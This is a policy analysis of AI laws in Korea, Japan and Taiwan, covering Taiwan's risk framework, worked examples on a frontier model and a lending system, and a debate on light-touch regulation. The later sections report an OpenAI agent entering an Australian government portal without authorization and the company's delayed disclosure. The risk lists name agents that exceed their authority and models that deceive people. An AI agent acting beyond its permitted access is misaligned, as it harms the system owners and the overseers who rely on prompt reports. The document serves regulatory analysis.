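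The deadline is the Act's most useful tool because it applies to every ministry and anyone can check whether it has been met. Ministries can change their own regulations, but they need the legislature, which overruled the cabinet on the Basic Act itself, to pass new statutes and amendments. The Act also sets no consequence for missing the deadline. A ministry with little interest in AI could conclude that its laws already conform and do almost nothing.

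Until the changes are complete, officials have three rules to follow:

| Situation | What officials should do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The Act does not regulate the matter | Apply other laws | 1 |
| Rules on AI development and use clash with other rules | Favour new technologies and services, if this is consistent with the seven principles | 11 |
| Existing rules do not cover the matter | The sector ministry consults the NSTC, then interprets and applies the Act | 18 |

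The rule on gaps probably does more to permit new services than to protect people from them. If no regulation mentions AI tutors, for example, the education ministry could rely on the Act to allow them in schools. If no regulation requires clinics to tell patients that AI wrote their diagnosis, the health ministry could cite the transparency principle and recommend that clinics do so. It would have trouble punishing a clinic that ignored the recommendation, because the principle is addressed to the government.

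Chang tests the rule on clashes with the example of Taiwan's National Library, which must let visitors read every master's and doctoral thesis on its premises, even if the author has refused to publish it. As part of the government, the library might argue that favouring new technology allows it to copy those theses into a language model's training data. Chang thinks it could not, because the copying would be inconsistent with the seven principles. The economics ministry, which is responsible for copyright, can use the two-year review to settle such cases. Chang wants it to make AI developers disclose the works they use and obtain licences for them.

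## Taiwan's risk classification framework

Under Article 16 of Taiwan's Basic Act, each ministry writes risk rules for its own sector using a common method from MODA. MODA published version 1.0 of that method, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (the AI risk classification framework), on 7 July 2026. It took effect immediately, according to the Central News Agency.

The framework is a manual for officials. It does not directly bind anyone outside government and does not cover military AI, according to Tseng and Cheng in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. Companies will have to comply only with the rules that ministries later base on it.

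MODA seems to have expected those rules to be strict. Its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, an English summary from the drafting stage, describes them as "legally binding and directly enforceable". The final text puts more weight on promoting innovation and prioritizes support and guidance. When ministries assess a risk, they must also consider what the public would lose if an industry did not adopt AI.

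### Twenty risks

The framework lists 20 risks in three groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the system itself | Security holes, unexplainable decisions, behaviour that departs from human intentions, dangerous capabilities, privacy breaches, infringement of intellectual property, unfair bias, false or misleading output |
| Problems in use | Over-reliance, loss of human autonomy, illegal content, fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks, AI agents that exceed their authority |
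| Effects on society and the environment | Hasty release under competitive pressure, concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, loss of value of human creative work, environmental damage, large-scale manipulation of public opinion |

The Act requires MODA to consult international standards, and the framework names two as useful references for companies. ISO 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Many of the 20 entries closely resemble the categories in the AI Risk Repository, a database MIT researchers released in 2024, although the framework does not cite it. Yu and colleagues trace the Act's seven principles to documents from the G7, the OECD, the EU and Singapore.

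MODA did not adopt the EU's risk tiers. According to *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), a blog post on cloud security, MODA's deputy minister has stressed that Taiwan classifies risks but does not grade them. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because officials still have to decide whether each use of AI is high-risk.

### How a ministry classes a use

Officials fill in a form for each use of AI in the industries they regulate:

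| Step | What officials do | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take stock | Describe the use, the technology, and the people who develop it, run it, use it or feel its effects | Free text |
| Identify | Compare the use with all 20 risks | Yes, no, not applicable |
| Assess | Judge whether each risk they found could cause serious harm | Yes, no, too early to tell |
| Respond | Check how well existing measures cover the risk, and plan what is missing | Sufficient, partial, insufficient, none |

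The third step is to classify the use. It is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if no harm has occurred yet. If it is too early to tell, the ministry has to monitor the use, collect data and feedback, and reassess it in the next round.

At this step, officials must ignore any protection from existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards. A company therefore cannot keep its product out of the high-risk class by promising good safeguards, which might later fail. The drawback is that the class could become very large, because almost any use of AI in medicine, banking or transport could cause serious harm without these protections.

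The risks to society and the environment are the hardest to assess for a single use of AI. One of the framework's examples of serious harm is large-scale AI training that uses enough electricity to affect Taiwan's carbon targets. A health ministry could hardly decide how much of that harm to attribute to one hospital's software.

In Taiwan, only the ministry decides a product's risk class, so no product is high-risk until officials have classified it. In Korea, a company makes the first judgement about its own system and can get it wrong. The four steps omit the consultation with MODA that Article 5 of the Act requires before a product must carry a warning.

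### A hospital triage tool

If an emergency department used software that ranks patients by urgency based on their symptoms and vital signs, Taiwan's health ministry would first list the developer, the hospital, the nurses and the patients. The Taiwanese form has a place for affected third parties, whereas Korea's Act, as its ministry interprets it, mainly protects the hospital as the "user".

The ministry would then go through the 20 risks. Seven of its answers might look like this:

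| Risk | What could happen | Could it cause serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Security holes | An attacker changes the rankings | Yes, to life |
| Unexplainable decisions | After a death, nobody can work out why the patient ranked low or who is responsible | Yes, to life |
| Unfair bias | The software underrates symptoms in groups that are rare in its training data | Yes, to life |
| Over-reliance | Nurses accept a wrong ranking and treatment comes too late | Yes, to life |
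| Privacy breaches | Patient records leak | Possibly, to basic rights |
| Environmental damage | The software uses a little electricity | Risk not identified |
| Agents that exceed their authority | The software only ranks patients and takes no action | Not applicable |

This use would almost certainly be high-risk, because the framework's examples of serious harm include medical errors with unclear responsibility, unfair allocation of medical resources, and automated decisions that delay emergency care.

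The nurses' power to overrule the software probably would not change the result under Taiwan's framework. The framework does not state whether human review is one of the safeguards officials should ignore, but it lists over-reliance as a risk, and people often do not overrule a machine even when they can. The same tool would probably fall outside Korea's high-impact category, because Korea's guideline covers health care only where medical staff cannot actively intervene.

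In the last step, the ministry would compare these risks with existing rules. The law on medical devices may cover some malfunctions. The health ministry's guidelines of 29 May 2026 would probably not apply, because they cover generative AI and a program that only predicts urgency does not generate content. The ministry could then require an independent audit, event logs, or a way for patients to complain.

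### What follows from the class

A high-risk classification has only two compulsory consequences. The ministry should require the businesses it regulates to display precautions or warnings, and the government must settle liability and redress under Article 17.

The rule on warnings partly clarifies whom Article 5 of the Act binds. MODA evidently reads the article as an instruction to ministries, which then pass the duty on to companies. The rule does not specify who would read the warning, and in the triage example, a notice on the nurse's screen would do little for the patient.

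Everything else is optional. A ministry can choose from these measures, or combine them, in proportion to the risk:

- industry codes of conduct, with public praise or priority in government purchasing for companies that follow them
- checklists, training and advice, especially for small companies
- duties to explain a system or to disclose that AI produced something
- approval before launch, which can include impact assessments, outside audits and technical records

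A ban is possible only if the use causes one of the harms listed in Article 5 and current technology cannot control the risk. Bans and other binding duties need a basis in other law, so the form helps a ministry decide what to require but does not give it the power to impose those requirements. The form also has a field for whether a new measure might hold back AI, which gives a cautious ministry a reason to choose guidance over binding rules.

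### Sector rules so far

No ministry appears to have published a completed form, a list of high-risk uses or a binding rule based on the framework by early December 2026. Several have issued or planned their own guidance. The table below lists this guidance and is based mainly on *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026), an article sponsored by the law firm Lee and Li.

| Authority | Guidance | Status |
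|---|---|---|
| Financial Supervisory Commission | AI in the financial industry | Issued June 2024 |
| Health ministry | Generative AI in medical institutions | Issued 29 May 2026 |
| Labour ministry | AI in personnel decisions and workplace monitoring | In preparation in mid-2026 |
| National Communications Commission | AI in media and communications | In preparation in mid-2026 |

Both of the documents already issued are older than the framework, so neither can be a result of it.

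Finance is the best test of whether the framework can produce rules, because the Financial Supervisory Commission already inspects and licenses financial companies. Its 2024 guidelines cover fairness, privacy, security and transparency from an AI system's purchase to its retirement. They are not binding, but Tseng expects inspectors, auditors and licensing officials to refer to them, which would make them a standard of care in practice. A bank that ignored them would then risk trouble with its regulator.

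The commission could easily identify high-risk uses. The framework's examples include people being refused credit without an explanation or a chance to appeal, and groups being excluded from basic financial services. Tseng expects further guidance on credit scoring, fraud detection, customer service and investment advice, but guidance cannot settle who is liable when a credit model is wrong.

Five months is a short time to write regulations, and ministries have until January 2028. It would be more worrying if they had published no classifications by mid-2027, because a ministry that needs a new statute has to leave the legislature time to pass it.

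### How government agencies assess their own AI

Article 19 of Taiwan's Basic Act requires the government to assess the risks of using AI in its own work, plan how to deal with them, and adopt rules or internal controls. The article sets no deadline, but in May 2026 the premier told agencies at all levels to finish their risk assessments by July and put internal control rules in place within a year, according to the Taipei Times.

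The government does not appear to have published how many agencies met the July deadline, or any of their assessments. The deadline for controls has not passed.

Taichung, one of Taiwan's largest cities, had not finished its AI guidelines when the ethics office of its housing department used Google's Gemini to make a publicity picture in August 2026. The picture included China's national emblem. City councillor Huang Shou-ta complained that the city had no rules on which uses were allowed, who checked the results or who was responsible, although Taipei and New Taipei had guidelines. The head of the digital bureau promised to finish Taichung's by the end of the year, 台灣好新聞 reported.

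Taichung was not late with its controls, and one city is weak evidence about the rest. But Huang also asked the bureau to survey how departments were using AI, which suggests that nobody had done so. A proper risk assessment would have had to start with such a survey.

In January 2026, MODA issued the first version of its *公部門人工智慧應用參考手冊*, a 95-page handbook for agencies on AI in the public sector. It covers risk management, data security, governance, and practical matters such as how to define a project and accept the finished system.

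MODA has also published three impact assessments, on children, human rights and gender, which are separate from the agencies' own. The legislature requested them in a resolution when it passed the Act, and MODA released them on 22 March 2026, within the three-month deadline. According to MODA's *AI Impact Assessment*, experts answered questionnaires about the likelihood and severity of various harms. The Central News Agency reported that deepfakes were among the top three risks in all three reports.

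These reports are about AI in society generally. The human rights report, for example, is a self-described provisional stocktaking that covers public administration, job matching, financial risk control and the management of workers. It can help an agency decide what to look for but does not show which systems agencies run or whether those systems are safe. MODA is considering a permanent mechanism to repeat the exercise.

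### The AI Evaluation Center

Taiwan's public testing body is the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center (AIEC). MODA set it up with the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public research organisation. In March 2024, the two institutes drafted guidelines for MODA's digital industry agency on testing AI products and systems, so the testing scheme is older than the Act.

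Yu and colleagues describe its work on large language models. Evaluators stress-test the models, try to manipulate them with hostile prompts, and check whether they follow safety guidelines. The evaluators are particularly concerned about invented facts, leaks of private data and answers that nobody can trace to a source.

The framework does not mention the AIEC, and a ministry can complete all four steps without testing a product. This is reasonable for the assessment step, which considers how much harm a use could do if its safeguards failed. Testing matters more in the response step, when the ministry must know whether a particular triage program is accurate enough to allow. The framework lets ministries require audits by recognised third parties, and the AIEC might suit that role, but the Act does not require developers to submit models to the centre.

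### Highly capable models

Like the Act, the framework has no separate class for general-purpose models and no compute threshold, but several of its 20 risks concern very capable AI. These include dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving or manipulating people, acquiring resources without human direction, and developing new abilities. They also include AI whose goals depart from what its developers intended, and agents that gain unauthorized access or set off chain reactions among themselves that people cannot stop in time.

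The examples of serious harm are just as direct, including AI that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances, paralyses the national payment settlement system, or breaks into government systems. Korea's rules for high-performance AI describe risk in much more general terms.

The framework still classifies uses sector by sector, so, like the Act, it has difficulty addressing dangers that come from a model's abilities. If the health ministry found a chatbot dangerous in clinics, it could restrict the chatbot there, but the model would remain available everywhere else.

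A ministry can more easily protect the likely victims of an AI risk than regulate the developers. On 13 July 2026, six days after the framework appeared, the Financial Supervisory Commission issued guidance to financial institutions on the cybersecurity risks they face from frontier models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Supervisory Commission issued guidance on challenges and recommendations for financial industry* (2026). The models' developers are mostly foreign companies outside the commission's supervision.

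## One frontier model and one lending system under the three laws

The three laws compare as follows on 6 December 2026:

| | Korean Framework Act | Japanese Promotion Act | Taiwanese Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligations | Notices and labels; safety duties for high-impact and high-performance AI | Making AI policy and cooperating with it | Promoting AI, classifying its risks, bringing other laws into line |
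| Who has them | Companies that develop AI or provide it to others, including foreign ones | Mostly the national government; businesses must cooperate | Government bodies; companies only for warnings on products that a ministry has classed as high-risk |
| Enforcement | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | No enforcement body; the AI Strategic Headquarters coordinates policy | No enforcement body; sector ministries use their existing powers |
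| High-impact AI | AI in a listed field that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | No category | "High-risk" uses, which ministries identify with MODA's framework |
| High-performance AI | At least 10^26 training operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects | No category | No category |
| Heaviest sanction | Order to suspend a service; fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) | Guidance and advice | None |
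| In force | All duties, but MSIT generally defers investigations and fines until at least 22 January 2027 | The whole Act | The whole Act, but no ministry has published a high-risk classification |
| Proposed | Binding notices on high-impact and high-performance AI; several bills to amend the Act | Safety duties, incident reports, orders and penalties for providers of high-performance AI | Sector rules; guidelines on labels and on AI in employment |

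This section applies the three laws to two invented products. The first is a general-purpose model that a foreign company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company sells it by subscription in all three countries and has no office in any of them. The second is a loan-screening system that a local bank bought from a software vendor. It automatically rejects applicants with low scores and sends the others to a loan officer.

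### The frontier model before launch

Only Korea requires the foreign company to do anything before launch. The model meets Korea's compute threshold, and a leading general model almost certainly uses state-of-the-art technology. If it can also help users attack computer networks, it probably poses a broad and serious risk, so the company has safety duties under Article 32.

MSIT's guidelines make these duties more specific. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the people who assess the risks should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and should update their assessment every quarter. The company should send its documents to MSIT within three months of determining that the model meets the tests. If it later modifies the model in a way that increases the risk, or discovers a new risk, it has a month to send more documents.

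The Korean rules work more like a filing duty than a licence, because the company does not need MSIT's approval to launch. Subscribers could therefore be using the model for weeks before the ministry reads anything about its dangers.

The company also needs a Korean representative, because a developer of this size would easily earn 10 billion won a year from AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists submitting the safety results as one of the representative's tasks.

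In early 2026, Article 32 could affect only foreign developers because, as Sangchul Park notes, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Strictly enforcing a rule that applies only to American companies is awkward for Korea. Park adds that the government has weighed the views of American technology companies carefully, partly because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes.

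Japan's Act has no such duties. Its general duty to cooperate probably covers the company, since Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says parliamentary discussions made clear that lawmakers expected the Act to apply to foreign businesses. Japan's guideline asks businesses to make their AI adequately safe, but the company can launch without showing anyone that it has done so.

In Taiwan the company has nothing to file either. Ministries classify uses of AI, so the health ministry could examine the model once hospitals began using it. No ministry would have a reason to examine it as a product for general subscribers.

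### What subscribers learn

In Korea, the company must give subscribers advance notice and mark the output. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare these notices in Korean.

Neither Japan's Act nor Taiwan's requires the company to tell subscribers anything. Subscribers in both countries may still see much the same labels, because the EU's transparency duties have applied since August 2026 and a company that sells in the EU has little reason to remove the labels elsewhere.

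Korean subscribers may also have rights under telecommunications law. In January 2026, the Korea Media and Communications Commission issued a guideline that treats AI services as broadly subject to the rules protecting telephone and internet customers. Park thinks this extends those rules too far. In 2023, Korea's Supreme Court cancelled the commission's sanctions against Facebook for rerouting its network connections, which had slowed the service for Korean users. The court held that the slowdown was not the kind of harm to users that telecommunications law prohibits. A company that sells AI subscriptions could use that judgment to challenge a similar sanction.

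### After an attack on a hospital

Suppose a subscriber uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and doctors have to postpone operations for two days. Under the Korean guidelines, the company should send MSIT a first report within 24 hours and follow-ups within seven and 15 days. The August 2026 draft notice would make these deadlines binding.

The Japanese and Taiwanese laws do not require the company to inform anyone. In Taiwan, the hospital may have to report the attack under the cyber security law if the government has designated the hospital as critical infrastructure. The report would probably not mention the model, because a hospital cannot easily find out which software an attacker used. The company's logs may be the only evidence that the model was involved.

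Privacy law does require the company to report leaks of its subscribers' data. In July 2023, two and a half years before the Framework Act took effect, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for failing to promptly report a leak that affected 687 ChatGPT users in Korea. The commission could act only because the leak involved personal data. A privacy regulator would have no similar case against a developer whose model helped someone else attack a hospital.

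### If the company refuses to cooperate

In Korea, a refusal can lead to a corrective order and then a fine, but it is uncertain which of these steps MSIT would take before the grace period ends. Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders, while Shin & Kim lists them among the measures MSIT has deferred. If patients died because of the attack, MSIT's exception for loss of life would apply, and the ministry could investigate at once.

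Japan can only give advice, although according to Chambers the government may also publish the company's name if it considers this necessary. The Act does not mention naming, so a company might contest being named. A planned amendment would add orders and penalties.

Taiwan's Basic Act gives officials no way to respond to a refusal. The government could tell its own agencies to stop using the model, as it did in early 2025 with the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it would need another law to restrict private subscriptions.

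Korea's dealings with DeepSeek show how effective an existing law can be. In February 2025, the company suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the privacy commission's recommendation, and it resumed them in April after changing how it handled personal data. The commission achieved this without an AI law in force, and probably faster than MSIT could have through an investigation and an order. But the commission acted because of how DeepSeek handled personal data, and it would have no ground to act against a model that fully protected its subscribers' data but helped people make weapons.

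### The same model with less compute

If the company had trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under Article 32. It would still have to give notice, mark the output, check whether the model was high-impact and appoint a representative, who would have no safety results to submit.

The company would not have to tell MSIT about the attack on the hospital, even if this version were as good at hacking as the larger one.

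The exemption might not last. The Korean count is cumulative, so 2 × 10^25 further operations, a quarter of the original amount, would bring the total to the 10^26 threshold. A company that kept improving its model through reinforcement learning could reach the threshold after launch, and would then have to meet the safety duties for a product already in use.

The company may not save much work by staying below the Korean threshold if it also sells in the EU. Both versions are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the company would presumably already have to assess serious risks there. The main difference is that Korean officials would receive the company's assessment of the larger model but would have to ask for a copy of the assessment of the smaller one.

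In Japan and Taiwan, the smaller version has the same legal position as the larger one. Japan's planned amendment would not necessarily treat the two differently either, because its criteria may also include what models can do.

### The lending system in Korea

In Korea, the vendor has most of the duties because loan screening is a listed field and the scores determine who is rejected. The vendor must therefore complete the review and the other measures for high-impact AI before launch.

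The bank's position is less clear. According to Park, MSIT considers a company that buys a system and uses it on its own applicants to be a user. Eichen, however, says "AI-using" operators include businesses that provide services with off-the-shelf AI, which would cover the bank. Asia Business Daily's *The Era of Artificial Intelligence Brings Greater Legal and Ethical Responsibilities* also reported that banks using AI to screen loans would have new duties under the Act's decree, including risk management.

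Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, seems to assume that financial companies can have such duties. It describes its revised AI guidelines of June 2026 as self-regulatory and lets companies decide how to apply them according to their resources and risks, but it says companies using high-impact AI should follow the Framework Act. That advice would have little purpose if financial companies were never operators. It does not bind MSIT or the courts, but it gives a cautious bank a reason to prepare a risk plan.

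If the bank is a user, the vendor has to tell the bank that the system uses AI, but the notice rule doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants. Article 3 of the Act states that people affected by AI should be able to obtain a clear explanation of how it reached a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. DLA Piper calls this a right but doesn't list it among the grounds for investigations and fines. An applicant who receives no explanation can complain, but MSIT may have no power to act.

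A bank may have a second problem if the vendor built the system on the frontier model. A vendor that builds a general model into a high-impact system becomes that system's developer. According to Eichen, this integration can also transfer the safety duties for a high-performance model to the vendor. A small vendor could therefore need quarterly assessments of a model it did not train and cannot inspect. It would avoid this by using the version trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, so the rule gives vendors a reason to choose models below the threshold, whether or not they are safer.

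### Existing law on loan applicants

Privacy and credit law do more for a rejected loan applicant in Korea than the AI law does. Yang (양, 2025) notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act protects people whose data an AI system processes. They can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on the person's consent or is needed for a contract. Since banks routinely ask loan applicants for consent, the right to an explanation is probably more useful.

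Korea's Credit Information Act is more specific. It lets applicants ask a bank whether it evaluated them automatically, what the result was, and which main criteria and data it used. They can also submit information in their favour and ask the bank to recalculate the result.

Both Korean statutes apply only when no person takes part in the evaluation. At the hypothetical bank, they protect applicants whom the system rejects automatically, but not those whose files reach the loan officer. The Framework Act covers both groups but mainly protects the bank, so it does not work well with the two statutes.

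Japan and Taiwan have no general right of this kind:

| | Can applicants get an explanation? | Can they ask for a new decision? | Who can order the bank to change its practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes, of a fully automated evaluation | Yes, by asking the bank to recalculate | Financial and privacy regulators |
| Japan | Regulator expects banks to give reasons as far as possible | No general right | Financial Services Agency |
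| Taiwan | No general right; they can ask to see their own data | No general right; they can have incorrect data corrected | Financial Supervisory Commission |

In its supervisory guidelines, Japan's Financial Services Agency tells banks to be able to explain why they refused a loan, as far as possible and in a way that suits the customer. Because the rule concerns the refusal, it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. It could help the applicants in the second group more than Korean privacy law does. A bank that does not understand its vendor's system would have trouble complying.

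The non-binding guidelines that Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission issued in 2024 give loan applicants no right to an explanation. If the commission classed loan screening as high-risk, the resulting warning might disclose that the bank uses AI, but it would not entitle applicants to know why the bank rejected them.

### When the lending system makes a mistake

Suppose a software error makes the system treat income from part-time work as zero, and the bank wrongly rejects several thousand people before anyone notices. None of the three AI laws requires the bank or the vendor to report this. Korea requires incident reports only for high-performance AI.

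MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI asks operators to try to compensate users after an incident. If the bank counts as the user, the vendor would compensate the bank, which could have relied on its contract anyway, as Park points out. The rejected applicants would have to sue or complain to the financial regulator.

Financial regulators in all three countries can demand information from the bank and require it to correct problems, and they have some means of preventing them. Korea's Financial Services Commission introduced a system to verify AI credit-scoring models in 2023, according to its *FSC Introduces Verification System for AI-driven Credit Scoring Model* (2023). Its first AI guidelines, from 2021, asked banks that used AI in loan screening for internal controls, an approval procedure and a separate person in charge, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission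 Unveils 'AI Guidelines in Finance'*. The 2026 version covers seven broad areas, including human supervision and the reliability of data and models, as Insurance Business' *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* reports.

Refusing to cooperate would be far riskier for the bank than for the vendor. Japan's Financial Services Agency can order a bank to improve its operations or suspend part of its business. Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission can fine a bank up to NT$50 million (about US$1.5 million) for failing to maintain proper internal controls, roughly 70 times the maximum fine under Korea's Framework Act. Taiwan's AI law itself has no fines.

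The vendor has no banking licence, so financial regulators influence it mainly through what the bank demands in its contract. The Korean Act adds to this by letting MSIT order the vendor directly to fix its risk management, which would also protect applicants at other banks that bought the same system.

### Differences in kind and in degree

Of the three laws, only Korea's gives officials a list of duties they can use to decide whether the frontier model's company has broken the law. In Japan, the company's only firm duty is to cooperate with policies that are themselves mostly voluntary. In Taiwan, a ministry is the body most likely to breach the Basic Act, for example by failing to review its laws by January 2028. A Taiwanese citizen who is worried about the model can criticize the government for not making rules, but cannot accuse the company of a breach.

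Most of the remaining differences are smaller than they look. A fine of thirty million won would matter little to a company that can train such a model, so it differs little from no fine. None of the three countries requires approval before launch, and none of the acts gives an injured person a claim to compensation. All three countries leave most of the details of safe conduct to guidelines.

Japan's planned amendment would give companies safety and reporting duties of their own, as Korea's law does, removing the main difference between the two. The countries would still differ in which models they cover, how high the penalties are and how quickly the state can act. Taiwan would be the only one of the three without such duties for developers of highly capable models.

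The three countries group differently for the lending system. Each has a regulator that can examine banks and order changes, so supervision differs only in degree. Korea differs more fundamentally in two ways. The Framework Act gives the vendor duties of its own, and some applicants have a legal right to learn how a computer assessed them. That right matters more to a rejected applicant than the vendor's duties do, and it comes from privacy and credit laws that Korea adopted before its AI law.

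## Whether light-touch laws can govern advanced AI

A light-touch law relies on guidelines, advice and existing statutes, and either adds few binding duties or sets only small penalties for breaching them. Japan and Taiwan chose this approach. Korea's law has more duties but works much the same way for now, because its ministry has put off most enforcement. There is still little evidence on whether such laws can govern very capable AI, since even Japan's, the first to take full effect, is only 15 months old.

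### The case for a light law

Rules for frontier developers would mostly bind foreign companies in all three countries, while most of the economic gains would come from using AI at home. In Japan, the Cabinet Office's second basic plan cites a June 2026 projection that faster AI adoption will add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the growth not explained by more labour or capital. After ten years, output would be about 2% higher than otherwise (1.002^10 ≈ 1.02). A rule that slowed adoption by several years would therefore have a significant economic cost.

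Much of the regulation also comes from other jurisdictions. The EU and California already regulate the largest developers. New York has begun registering them and will require them to publish safety policies from 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). A company that makes its model safer for European users will usually sell the same model in Taiwan, so Taiwan gets some of the protection without writing its own rules.

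A government that waits can also write rules for harms that have occurred. Even the EU, which legislated early and in detail, has had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026). It also added a ban, effective on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

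ITIF argues that because Korea's Framework Act combines strategy, promotion and regulation, a badly drafted duty can also damage the parts that work. It thinks the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include statistical models in spreadsheets, which pose no new problem for regulators.

### The case against

Voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a government needs it most. A developer with nothing to hide loses little by answering officials' questions, but one whose model has just broken into another company's servers may hold back for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Some companies did not cooperate with Japan's inquiries, and Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the state's powers under the present Act are widely considered weak.

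The Stimson Center argues that Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. Japan may go further. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the outline presented on 27 November includes on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Jiji's report on the same outline gives no amounts, so these figures are tentative. The fine would be about 30 times Korea's but still small for a company like OpenAI. Prison might worry managers more, because a company can't serve the sentence for them, but only if Japanese courts can reach them.

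The third objection is that laws about particular uses of AI miss dangers in the model itself. The Stimson Center gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Under Korean criminal law, someone who makes such an image to distribute it can face up to five years in prison or a fine of about 50 million won. The Framework Act would only require xAI to label the picture. The police would have to find each offender separately, although the company could have stopped all of them by changing its product.

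Much of the disagreement over light-touch laws depends on how the harms of advanced AI will arrive. If the first serious incidents are small, a government can learn from them and add duties in time, but waiting will have been a mistake if the first is an attack that shuts down a power grid. Nobody can know in advance which will happen. The light-touch approach also assumes that the government will hear about small incidents, and there is some evidence on whether it does.

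### Getting information from foreign developers

The best evidence comes from Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorization. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and the company apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

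Australia had chosen the light approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws even though ministers had earlier proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. On 10 November 2026, less than five months after the breach, Albanese announced a safety regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies will have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The government has not yet set the penalties.

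The government did not know about the problem for three months, until OpenAI chose to tell it. It then changed course quickly, which supporters of light rules can cite in their favor. One case can't show how often developers stay silent, but it does show that even a large, well-known company may be slow to report when nothing requires it to.

If the same thing happened to a government portal in one of the three countries, the developer's duty to report would vary:

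| Law | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Korea, under the August 2026 draft notice | Probably, within 24 hours, if the model met all three tests for high-performance AI |
| Japan, at present | No |
| Japan, under the outline of November 2026 | Doubtful, because the duty is to report serious harm |
| Taiwan | No |

The Japanese answer under the planned law is the most troubling. The Australian portal was open to the public, and the information the agent took has since become public, so the damage was probably slight. But a light law depends on early warnings like this one. A government that wants to add duties as problems appear should require reports of an agent acting outside its instructions, even when it has done little harm. Australia's plan covers such cases, and the Korean draft might too, because it defines an incident broadly.

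A medium-sized country's main leverage over AI developers is access to its market. Korea's privacy commission used this leverage in 2025 to get DeepSeek to change how it handled personal data. Australia intends to attach duties explicitly to operating there. It is too early to know whether a frontier developer would leave a country of that size to avoid reporting incidents, but it seems unlikely, because writing a report costs far less than losing millions of customers. The leverage is much weaker against a developer that only publishes its model's weights, because the government has no local service to restrict.

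### Testing without a right of access

Japan's AI Safety Institute is supposed to evaluate highly capable models and collect information on their hacking abilities, but it has no legal right to examine unreleased models.

Voluntary access to models can work. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies had let them examine before release. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute in October 2025. Such arrangements give developers outside expertise and let them tell customers that a public body has checked the model.

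But Britain and the United States can offer developers more than most countries can. The American institute belongs to the developers' home government, and both countries have specialists in nuclear and biological weapons whom a private company could hardly hire. Japan may attract developers mainly as a customer. Under the second plan, ministries are to use highly capable models to search for weaknesses in the government's critical systems. Officials would learn a great deal about those models from using them, but would also come to depend on companies that the state wants to supervise.

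An institute can test a product already on sale without permission, for example by buying a subscription to a chatbot and checking whether it explains how to make nerve gas. ITIF proposed something similar for Korea's institute. Such tests would catch many of the important problems in a loan-scoring program or a medical chatbot.

Such tests reveal much less about a frontier model. An ordinary subscriber sees the model with its safeguards on, so the test cannot show what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around the safeguards. A subscriber also cannot see models that the developer uses only internally, or the logs that would show what an agent did during an incident. The developer could also close the institute's account if its terms of use forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards.

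Australia plans to deal with this partly through third-party evaluation, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The duty would fall on the developer, so the government would not need a large laboratory of its own. How strict the evaluations are would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the evaluator, because an evaluator that needs more work from the developer has a reason to be lenient.

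It is unclear how often developers have refused requests from the Korean and Japanese institutes. Both institutes could help settle this by publishing each year how many models they asked to examine, how many they received, and how long before release they received them. A government could then judge whether it needs a legal right of access, and companies that cooperate would get some credit.

### Compliance while fines are suspended

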